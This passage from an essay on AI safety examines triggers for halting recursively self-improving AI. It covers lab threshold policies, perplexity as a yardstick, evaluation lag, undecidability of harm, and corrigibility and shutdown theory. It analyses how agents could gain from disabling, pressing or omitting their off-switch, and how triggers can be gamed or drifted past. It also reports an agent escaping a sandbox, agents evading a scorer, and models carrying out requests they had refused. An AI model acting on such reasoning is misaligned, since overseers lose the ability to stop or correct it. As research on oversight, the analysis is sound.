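Section 4.3 relaxes the promise further by letting OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and conclude from its own assessment that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

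In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set the threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, or two years of average progress in one year, while OpenAI uses a fivefold increase. At that point, Anthropic had to provide stronger safeguards or pause, but it could lower its requirements if a competitor was passing the threshold without equivalent protection. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it promised to delay development only if it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

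One level in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework applied when AI had made progress substantially faster than the historical rate, though the framework didn't specify how much faster. Another applied when a model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The framework called for tighter security and a review of the safeguards rather than an automatic halt, and noted that Google's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

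All three companies therefore left themselves room to respond to a competitor. That is understandable, but the threshold matters most when several companies are close to it, and each can then cite another as its reason to continue.

### The criticism of OpenAI's red line

*OpenAI's red line* argues that a threshold of several months at five times the 2024 rate of progress comes too late. If "several months" means six, that is two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate. The post puts the total at roughly three years once the climb to the fivefold rate is included. It also doubts that acceleration would stop at fivefold. A twofold threshold over the same six months would allow only about a year of progress. The post rejects the other condition, a superhuman research scientist, because a model that meets it can already do AI research better than the best people.

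The post also argues that nobody could show that the threshold had been crossed. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to judge whether two releases represent equal progress, or specify how long "several months" is. Even the best-measured trends are uncertain. The research group Epoch estimates that training methods double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range. A fivefold acceleration would probably be noticeable despite that uncertainty, but a smaller one might not.

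The last objection is that OpenAI judges itself. The system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes outside tests of its biological and cyber abilities, but self-improvement was the only category of dangerous ability that no outside organisation had evaluated.

The post proposes a replacement based on "time horizon", a measure that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, uses to compare models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Development would halt when the horizon reached two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper that a leading conference would accept. An independent body would measure the horizon. The post estimated that this would leave about two years to prepare at the current rate, with the horizon doubling about every three and a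 half months.

"Two months" is a clear improvement on "superhuman", but it also needs a definition. Two calendar months are about 1,460 hours, while two months of office work are about 330. At the same doubling rate, the difference amounts to more than seven months of progress. People could quickly agree on which meaning to use, but it is hard to see how they could agree on what "superhuman research-scientist" means.

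### Speed, share of work and test scores

The company thresholds mostly measure the speed of research. That is close to what people fear about recursive self-improvement, but a laboratory may also speed up because it has bought more chips or hired more people. The speed can only be measured in retrospect, over a long enough period, which is why OpenAI's threshold has to include those several months.

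The share of work that AI does is easier to count. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of a project and finishes its part instantly, while people take as long as before to do the rest. The project then runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed and 80% to reach OpenAI's fivefold threshold. The 26% of research and development that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026 would produce at most a 1.35-fold speed-up. In practice, AI can also help people with the remaining part, or slow them down by producing work they have to check. At Google DeepMind, AI made more than 90% of code changes, but the company saw no significant speed-up.

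A share also doesn't show who is in control. A trigger set at fully autonomous improvement would miss a laboratory where one person approves all of the AI's proposals without reading them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation, has taken up a wider problem that includes this one. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

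Triggers based on an AI's configuration seem more promising than a single percentage threshold. An agent that tunes a small model and submits every change to a reviewer differs from one that can start its own training runs and replace itself with the result, even if both do 40% of the work. But there is no agreement yet on which configurations should be triggers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like", and the institute is working with developers on guidance.

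Outsiders can check test scores, which show what a system can do regardless of why it improved. But scores stop being informative once systems approach the maximum, and a system that uses a test to guide its self-improvement may improve more on that test than on anything else. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this to some extent on Polyglot. Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but testing for a two-month horizon requires tasks that take skilled people about two months, and these are expensive to produce.

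### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different yardstick. When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its loss is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

Perplexity is *e* raised to this number, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that predicts better has a lower loss.

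In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that training a predictor on a very large amount of data produces the intelligence that most other AI techniques harness. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It also reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

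*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one. A trigger set at 0.70 might therefore have seemed distant in 2025 but urgent a year later.

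A week after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built a proposal around the measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

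Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI had recently lost development time to caution when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The pause stopped the project, but it was prompted by an incident rather than a measured rate of improvement.

As Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is a little harsh on a proposal meant to start negotiations, but it is correct about the current text, because a trigger can't take effect until its threshold is set. Developers may also be slow to agree on a number.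 The Information reports in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it expects OpenAI to find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, usually after it has learned to predict text. It can make a model much better at those tasks without lowering the loss that OpenAI measures, because OpenAI measures the base model before this later training.

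OpenAI's own account supports part of this objection. Written step-by-step reasoning does not reduce perplexity, as overfeed.news reports, although it greatly helps models solve difficult problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a clearer case, because its language model stayed the same from the first round to the last, and so did the model's perplexity. A perplexity trigger would miss changes to the program around the model.

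A developer close to the limit could also game the test by leaving data that resembles the test text out of the first stage of training, measuring a loss high enough to seem safe, and adding the data later.

O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that a model's perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens. Two equally capable models can get very different figures. Measuring the loss per character or per byte would remove much of the difference due to tokens, but companies would still need a common text. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, which other companies can't use. O’Shei's broader objection, that perplexity doesn't reveal what an agent will do with access to a real system, is harder to fix. O’Shei would instead test how agents behave in isolated environments.

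Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is more favourable, calling perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. This seems the most sensible way to use it. A sudden fall in loss during training is an early, easily measured sign that a model may have new abilities, and developers could be required to respond to it by running the slower tests that O'Shei wants. It would be a mistake to treat a steady loss as evidence that nothing has changed.

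### What a delay in measurement costs

A system may keep improving while those slower tests run. If its capability grows by a fraction *g* each day and a test takes *d* days, the system is (1 + *g*)ᵈ times as capable at the end of the test as at the start.

If an evaluation takes 14 days and capability grows 5% a day, capability will have about doubled (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 2) by the time anyone reads the report. At 20% a day, it will have grown about thirteenfold. The report may be accurate, but only about an earlier and much less capable version of the system.

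The wait between evaluations also delays detection. If a company starts a 14-day evaluation every 30 days, a dangerous ability that appears just after one evaluation starts will go unnoticed until the next one ends, 44 days later. The first row of the table uses the doubling time of METR's time horizon, three and a half months. The other two rates are hypothetical.

| Daily growth | Growth during a 14-day evaluation | Growth over 44 days |
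|---|---|---|
| 0.65% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 5% | 2 times | 8.6 times |
| 20% | 13 times | about 3,000 times |

At roughly the current pace, a two-week evaluation is tolerable. At the faster rates, a developer would have to stop the system well before it reached the level of concern. To keep the system below some level *C*, the developer would have to act on a reading of *C*/(1 + *g*)ᵈ, which is half of *C* at 5% a day and a thirteenth of *C* at 20%. This assumes that *g* stays constant, but it may rise during recursive self-improvement, so a margin based on last week's growth could be too small.

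Yudkowsky's counter avoids most of this delay because it checks every change, and Holtman's interlock can act before a change happens. But neither measures dangerous abilities directly, as a thorough evaluation tries to do. Another solution is to stop the AI's growth while the evaluation runs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under legislation he outlines, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and this wait would restrict one use of the new model rather than halt the project. It would leave ample time for a 14-day evaluation and for repeating it if the result is unclear.

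Development could continue during the wait with the help of the older model. If the time horizon kept doubling every three and a half months, it would still grow by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days. But the new model could not speed up development further, and that feedback is the part of the process that might run away. The rule would have to cover internal use as well as public release, because a model helps build its successor inside the company.

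The words "much stronger" also leave a loophole. A developer could divide one large advance into five small ones, none much stronger than the last, and never have to wait. Comparing each new model with the last model that went through a full wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor, would prevent this.

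## Whether any trigger can cover every dangerous change

Every trigger described so far misses some dangers, and no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether a modification is dangerous. A designer therefore can't build a trigger that always stops dangerous changes and never stops harmless ones. The proof is short, and its details show how much a designer can still do.

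### The halting problem and harm

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the "halting problem", which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. If such a decider existed, a programmer could write a second program that feeds its own code to the decider and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will finish and finishing if the prediction is that it will loop. The decider would therefore be wrong about the second program whatever it predicted.

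In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. For instance, no general procedure can decide whether a password checker accepts exactly one password.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose a procedure called Harm could always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, we could build a larger program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation, so that *T* can't hurt anyone, and then carries out a harmful action if *T* finishes. The larger program does harm exactly when *T* halts, so we could use Harm to determine whether *T* halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

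For example, *T* could search for positive whole numbers with *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, where *n* is greater than 2, and finish only if it found some. A program that would delete a hospital's records only after this search finished would be harmless, because no such numbers exist. But to be sure of that, a checker would have to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

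### Modified agents

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) reaches a similar result for agents whose code has changed. Nayebi mainly aims to design values that make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent should also pass these values on to any agents it creates. But an attacker could overwrite the values, so Nayebi asks whether a checker could tell if the altered agent would ever violate corrigibility, for instance by disabling its off switch.

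No procedure can detect every dangerous change for every agent and environment. The proof takes any program *P* and builds an agent that sits idle unless *P* halts, and then misbehaves. Deciding whether that agent is safe would require deciding whether *P* halts, which no procedure can do for every program. The proof holds no matter who wrote the new code, so it also covers changes that an agent makes to itself. Nayebi proves that no current oversight protocol, such as a debate between two AIs, can certify that an arbitrary agent will stay safe forever.

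A long enough simulation will show an agent's misbehaviour if it ever occurs, but no simulation can show that the agent will never misbehave, because it could do so after the simulation ends. The question becomes decidable when it covers only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi calls this case a "decidable island" and proves that a randomised check can answer the question in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A developer could prove the result to an outside verifier without revealing the model's weights.

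An agent that misbehaves at step 10,001 would still pass a check of 10,000 steps. Designers could pause the agent every 10,000 steps until it passes a check of the next 10,000, but each check has to cover enough steps to include the harm itself, not just the step that makes the harm unavoidable. The check also needs an accurate simulation of the agent's surroundings. A check that works by sampling can't distinguish a zero chance of misbehaviour from a tiny one. Three million clean runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance per run is below about one in a million. Nayebi considers such checks practical over thousands of tokens, but a coding agent that works all day may produce far more.

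### What the theorems leave open

The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* called containment impossible. The published 2021 version says that "total containment" is impossible, and adds that approximate methods might, at best, make the error rate arbitrarily low, but never zero. That is a much weaker conclusion, since safety engineers never achieve a zero error rate.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes the more basic objection that engineers work with particular programs, while Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary ones. People can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers have proved that a particular operating system correctly implements its specification.

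One example in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* now supports this reply. It concerns "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. In 2021, the busy beaver with five internal states had not been identified because about forty five-state programs were still unresolved. An online collaboration identified it in 2024, although no single procedure can identify the busy beaver for every size.

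CSER also suggests building AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* had rejected such restrictions because a system meant to tackle epidemics or poverty needs a general programming language and the whole state of the world as input. CSER seems right that solving hard problems doesn't require running every possible program. But its suggestion suits coding agents poorly because they routinely write and run new programs, and a self-modifying agent also writes its own next version. A restriction on the first version helps only if someone enforces it on all later ones. Designers could, for example, let the agent adjust only numerical settings within fixed ranges, or make it write its changes in a language whose programs always finish, but either rule would also limit what the agent could improve.

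In theory, the halting problem is solvable for any real computer because its memory is finite. A checker could run the program until it finished or the memory returned to an earlier state, which would mean it was looping. This is little help in practice because a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with almost 2,500 digits.

Accepting false trips is more useful. The theorems rule out a check that is always right, but they allow one that errs only by stopping harmless programs. A check that stopped every program containing a command to delete hospital records would stop the one with the Fermat search. This would be a false trip, because the program never reaches the command. But the check would catch every program that did delete the records, as long as it recognised every such command.

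*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that this kind of partial success isn't enough, because people can at best make AI safer, never completely safe, and no partial level of safety is acceptable when humanity's survival is at stake. The argument focuses on the worst case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence, and small risks do add up over many modifications. This is a serious argument against building such a system, but a poor one against fitting a trigger to a system that someone will build anyway, because the alternative is the same system without a trigger.

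### Permission by proof

A designer who accepts false trips can reverse the rule and allow a modification only if someone has proved it safe. Finding a proof may be impossible, but checking one is a mechanical task that always ends. Undecidable cases can then lead the mechanism to refuse safe improvements, but not to allow dangerous changes.

The model for this rule is the Gödel machine, the theoretical design that the Darwin Gödel Machine is named after. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and the utility it should maximise.

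The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now would bring higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search for a better rewrite, so the proof also has to show that waiting isn't worthwhile. Once the searcher finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

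A machine may correctly prove that a harmful rewrite raises its utility if the utility function leaves out that harm. A safety rule would need to require a different theorem, for instance that the new version can never write to files outside its own folder. It would also have to prevent the machine from replacing the proof checker with a less strict one. Even then, the proof would be only as reliable as its axioms about the hardware and the environment.

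Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber therefore accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements it can't prove, and that a real one must also ignore those whose proofs would take too long to find. He isn't troubled by this, reasoning that people couldn't do much without a proof either. The Darwin Gödel Machine is evidence against that view, since it improved using tests alone, and a strict proof rule would presumably have ruled out every change it made.

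Scrivens's distance-based gate accepts a new version only if it stays close enough to one already known to be safe, so it can also reject harmless changes. In the robot experiment, about 19% of random changes of the usual size were harmless, or roughly 95 in 500. The gate rejected all 500 because a typical change was about twenty times as large as the permitted distance. It accepted all 500 when Scrivens made the changes about thirty times smaller.

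Scrivens also tried the gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested inside the permitted region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it.

| System and changes | Changes tested | Accepted | Harmless changes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, usual size | 500 | 0 | about 95 |
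| Robot, about thirty times smaller | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 150 | 50 | 92 |

On GPT-2, the gate therefore rejects 92 harmless changes to block 8 unsafe ones. That tradeoff could be worthwhile if the system is dangerous enough. Scrivens projects that such a gate could accept about 500,000 out of a million modifications, but this assumes the changes are small enough for half of them to fall within the permitted distance.

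A proof also covers only the chosen definition of safety. Perplexity, for instance, doesn't measure whether GPT-2 would help a criminal. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter model, Scrivens's gate accepted 79% of training steps, and a simple safety check found no violations. A stricter check, using 50 prompts that covered five kinds of attack, found 20 violations that the simple check couldn't detect.

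### Drift and concealment

Gradual drift can get past a trigger that compares each version only with its predecessor. Suppose the trigger stops any version that takes unauthorized actions at least 5% more often than the last one. A hundred successive increases of 1% would all pass, and by the end the system would take such actions 2.7 times as often as at the start. A fixed early version is a better reference, but legitimate improvements also move the system away from it. Someone therefore has to update the reference from time to time, and each update leaves room for more drift.

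In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied how danger builds up within a single task. In their main example, an agent has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. It searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves the data to a file and sends a summary that includes raw customer data. Each step seems reasonable, but together they leak private information.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori used earlier runs to estimate how often agents move from one level to another. The monitor uses these estimates to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps, and intervenes if that chance is too high. In communication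 tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps.

The study used 357 runs of Claude models on 40 simulated tasks, with 72 set aside for testing. The monitor flagged 36 of the 38 test runs that contained a violation, the 94.7% that Perez cites, and 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately flagged only 20 of the runs with violations, and 13 of the safe ones.

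These results are less impressive than they look, because the type of task almost determined whether a violation occurred. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging runs. The monitor receives the type of task as an input. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), which is about as good as the monitor.

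The labels are also crude. Sending an email after reading sensitive data generally counts as a violation, even if the agent has removed the sensitive parts. And the agents didn't modify themselves, so the experiment doesn't test drift from one version to the next. So the 94.7% figure is not a good estimate of how well such a monitor would work on a self-modifying system.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "safety drift" for a different pattern. Several models explicitly refused a malicious request and then carried out parts of it, often starting with a harmless-looking step such as inspecting files. Their written refusals had no effect on the program running them, which kept prompting them for the next step. A trigger for this pattern is easy to define, because the program can end the run as soon as the model refuses.

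Even a well-defined trigger can fail if a system recognises that it is being tested, hides an ability or interferes with the measurement. Perez recounts one such case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them.

### Incomplete triggers

The computability argument rules out a trigger that is both complete and exact, but not triggers in general. A boiler's pressure cut-out is worth having even though it can't detect a crack in the vessel or a gas leak in the next room.

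The proof in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* also assumes, generously, that harm is a known operation that a program either carries out or doesn't. Designers of real systems don't have a list of every harmful action, so their triggers would be incomplete even if the halting problem were solvable. This limit seems more important in practice, and it is one reason to let someone stop a system on grounds that nobody wrote down beforehand.

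Designers can choose how much to refuse when they can describe the danger. Requiring proof for every change would stop most of the progress that makes self-modification attractive. Much less of that progress would be lost if designers required proof only for changes to the agent's monitor, its permissions or its ability to copy itself, and relied on tests for the rest. For example, a coding agent can improve a great deal without editing the log markers that its monitor reads.

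## Why a system might disable, press or fail to pass on its switch

A rule that protects an agent's monitor works only until the agent finds a way around it, and a capable agent is more likely to find one if it has something to gain by looking. Tamper resistance therefore depends on the agent's motives as well as on locks and permissions. Here, an agent has a motive to tamper when it expects tampering to serve its goals better than leaving the switch alone.

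Disabling the switch is the obvious failure. Pressing it can also be dangerous, because an agent that gains from being stopped may cause damage so that people stop it. Some researchers would nevertheless make shutdown a system's main goal. An agent indifferent to its switch may build a successor without one because leaving it out saves work.

### Five requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and keeps people able to correct it as it changes itself. They then narrow the problem to an agent with a single shutdown button, and look for a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) that meets five requirements:

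1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

The fourth requirement matters most for self-modification, because an agent could meet the other four and still write a new version of itself that ignores the button.

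Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no reason to mislead its programmers than penalize one for blocking the button, for deception, and for building agents without buttons. They argue that a penalized agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for methods the penalties don't cover.

### Making shutdown worth as much as work

Suppose an agent's normal work is worth 100 units to it and shutting down is worth 10, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. Its expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10, or 55. If it gives up 1 unit of work to jam the button and this cuts the chance of shutdown to 10%, its expected value rises to 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 10, or about 90, so it jams the button. If shutting down were worth 200, the agent would instead gain by getting someone to press the button.

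Utility indifference, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, removes both motives by adding a correction to the value of shutdown:

correction = expected value of work if nobody presses − expected value of shutdown if somebody does.

Here the correction is 100 − 10, or 90, so the agent expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. Jamming the button would lower its expected value from 100 to 99. If someone presses the button, the agent still shuts down, because adding 90 to the value of every option doesn't change which one is best.

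The correction has to change whenever the value of the agent's work changes. If the agent finds a way to make its work worth 500, a fixed correction of 90 leaves shutdown worth only 100, and the agent again has a reason to resist. A self-improving agent would change the value of its work constantly.

Even a perfectly updated correction fails the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the work is worth 100, but only 99 if the agent makes the machinery obey the shutdown button. Without that feature, the machinery would keep running after a shutdown, an outcome the designers score at −1,000. If the agent omits the feature, the correction is 100 − (−1,000), or 1,100, which brings the value of shutdown back to 100. The agent therefore compares 99 with 100 and leaves the feature out. A harsher penalty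 would make no difference, because the correction would cancel that too.

The same calculation applies to maintenance. If the button's cable frays and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1 unit, the agent has no reason to repair it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the technique as including a desire to preserve the switch through self-modification, but the correction above doesn't produce that desire.

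Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between the last two requirements. An agent that works exactly as if nobody will ever press the button won't use any resources to keep the button working. They ask how much it should use, and point out that "whatever it takes" is a bad answer because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that people could shut it down.

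They also found that the corrected agent may press its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching it is worth 5 on average. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so an outcome without a press would be worth 10, and the correction would raise the value of shutdown to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of heads. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this. Holtman's interlock takes that approach by having the agent plan in a simulated world where the button does nothing.

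Interruptions can also change what an agent learns by trial and error. If a warehouse robot gets more reward for working outdoors but staff carry it inside whenever it rains, it may learn to stay indoors because its outdoor work so often ends early. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent "safely interruptible" if interruptions don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They showed that one common learning method, Q-learning, already has this property under suitable conditions, while another, Sarsa, needs a small change. Safe interruptibility removes a reason to avoid interruptions, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to maintain the switch or build one into a successor.

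### Deferring to people out of uncertainty

An agent might have a positive reason to keep its switch if it were trying to do what people want but wasn't sure what that was. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

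Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the human to decide, a perfectly rational human who knows the action's value will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot therefore keeps the switch working, because the human's decision is based on information the robot lacks.

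But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, while acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10. When the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, it waits only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, only if it thinks the human is less likely than itself to be wrong.

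| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err mostly when little is at stake, but the same trade-off remains. They regard it as partly desirable, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the calculation uses the robot's own confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. A self-improving agent that learns more about people will usually become more confident, so it may stop deferring to an overseer it deferred to a month earlier.

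An agent may also be unsure how to achieve its goal but certain that the goal is right. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might carefully study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, because it is unsure. But it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is what matters.

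The result also depends on what the overseer knows. In the original model, the human knows what the action is worth, but a real overseer may know less than the agent. Suppose an agent knows that some files are duplicates, while its overseer sees only a command to delete 10,000 files and would stop it. An agent with exactly the overseer's goals could then achieve them better by bypassing the switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such cases and finds that giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less. So explaining an agent's work to its overseers won't necessarily make the agent more willing to wait for them.

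*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted another condition, which is that the agent must not be able to get the same information elsewhere. If it could learn what people want by reading their messages, it might disable the switch, read the messages, and then decide what to do.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, defend the approach but add requirements. They prove that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want. A standard neural network that produces a single best guess doesn't do this. They also show how training can make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, even when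 people can't rank them. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. An agent could mistake this inconsistency for error and so defer less. They propose letting people say that they can't compare the answers.

The approach also requires an agent that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises this objection and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. The method meets four of the five requirements directly, but needs an extension to cover new agents that the agent creates.

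### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) uses three theorems to show which properties of an agent give it a motive to interfere with its shutdown button. In these theorems, "prefers" describes what an agent reliably chooses, not what it feels.

The first theorem shows that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, doesn't mind tampering in itself, and gives up nothing by tampering.

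This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have one. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts before it shuts down, either early or late. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. Suppose that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. It can then be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs, because each early outcome can be exactly as good as only one late outcome. For example, if five facts with an early shutdown are exactly as good as three with a late one, they must be worse than four with a late one. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

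The third theorem drops the assumption that an agent can tamper with the button without giving anything up. It shows that an agent patient enough to sacrifice something now for a larger gain later will sometimes also make sacrifices to influence the button. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If it expects someone to shut it down before the second step, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and discover 101 instead. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful for long projects.

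Training an agent to dislike tampering would break an assumption of the first theorem, but Thornley doubts that developers could be confident in the result. An agent that learns not to block the button may still use other methods, such as misleading arguments, decoy buttons, or new versions of itself that ignore the button. Its dislike of tampering may also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large opportunity. *The Veto Variable* attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano the more hopeful view that training that rewards deference may produce a stable habit of accepting correction. The dispute is over whether that habit would hold in situations unlike the training.

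In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something foul to dropping it, but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may want to keep working until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't show that agents would resist shutdown when their actions threaten a catastrophe, unless they are badly confused about human wishes or care very little about them.

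This is a good objection to treating resistance as inevitable. But Thornley wants assurance that an agent won't tamper, and an agent that usually responds well to requests doesn't provide it. A self-modifying agent's concern for people's wishes would also have to survive every modification.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

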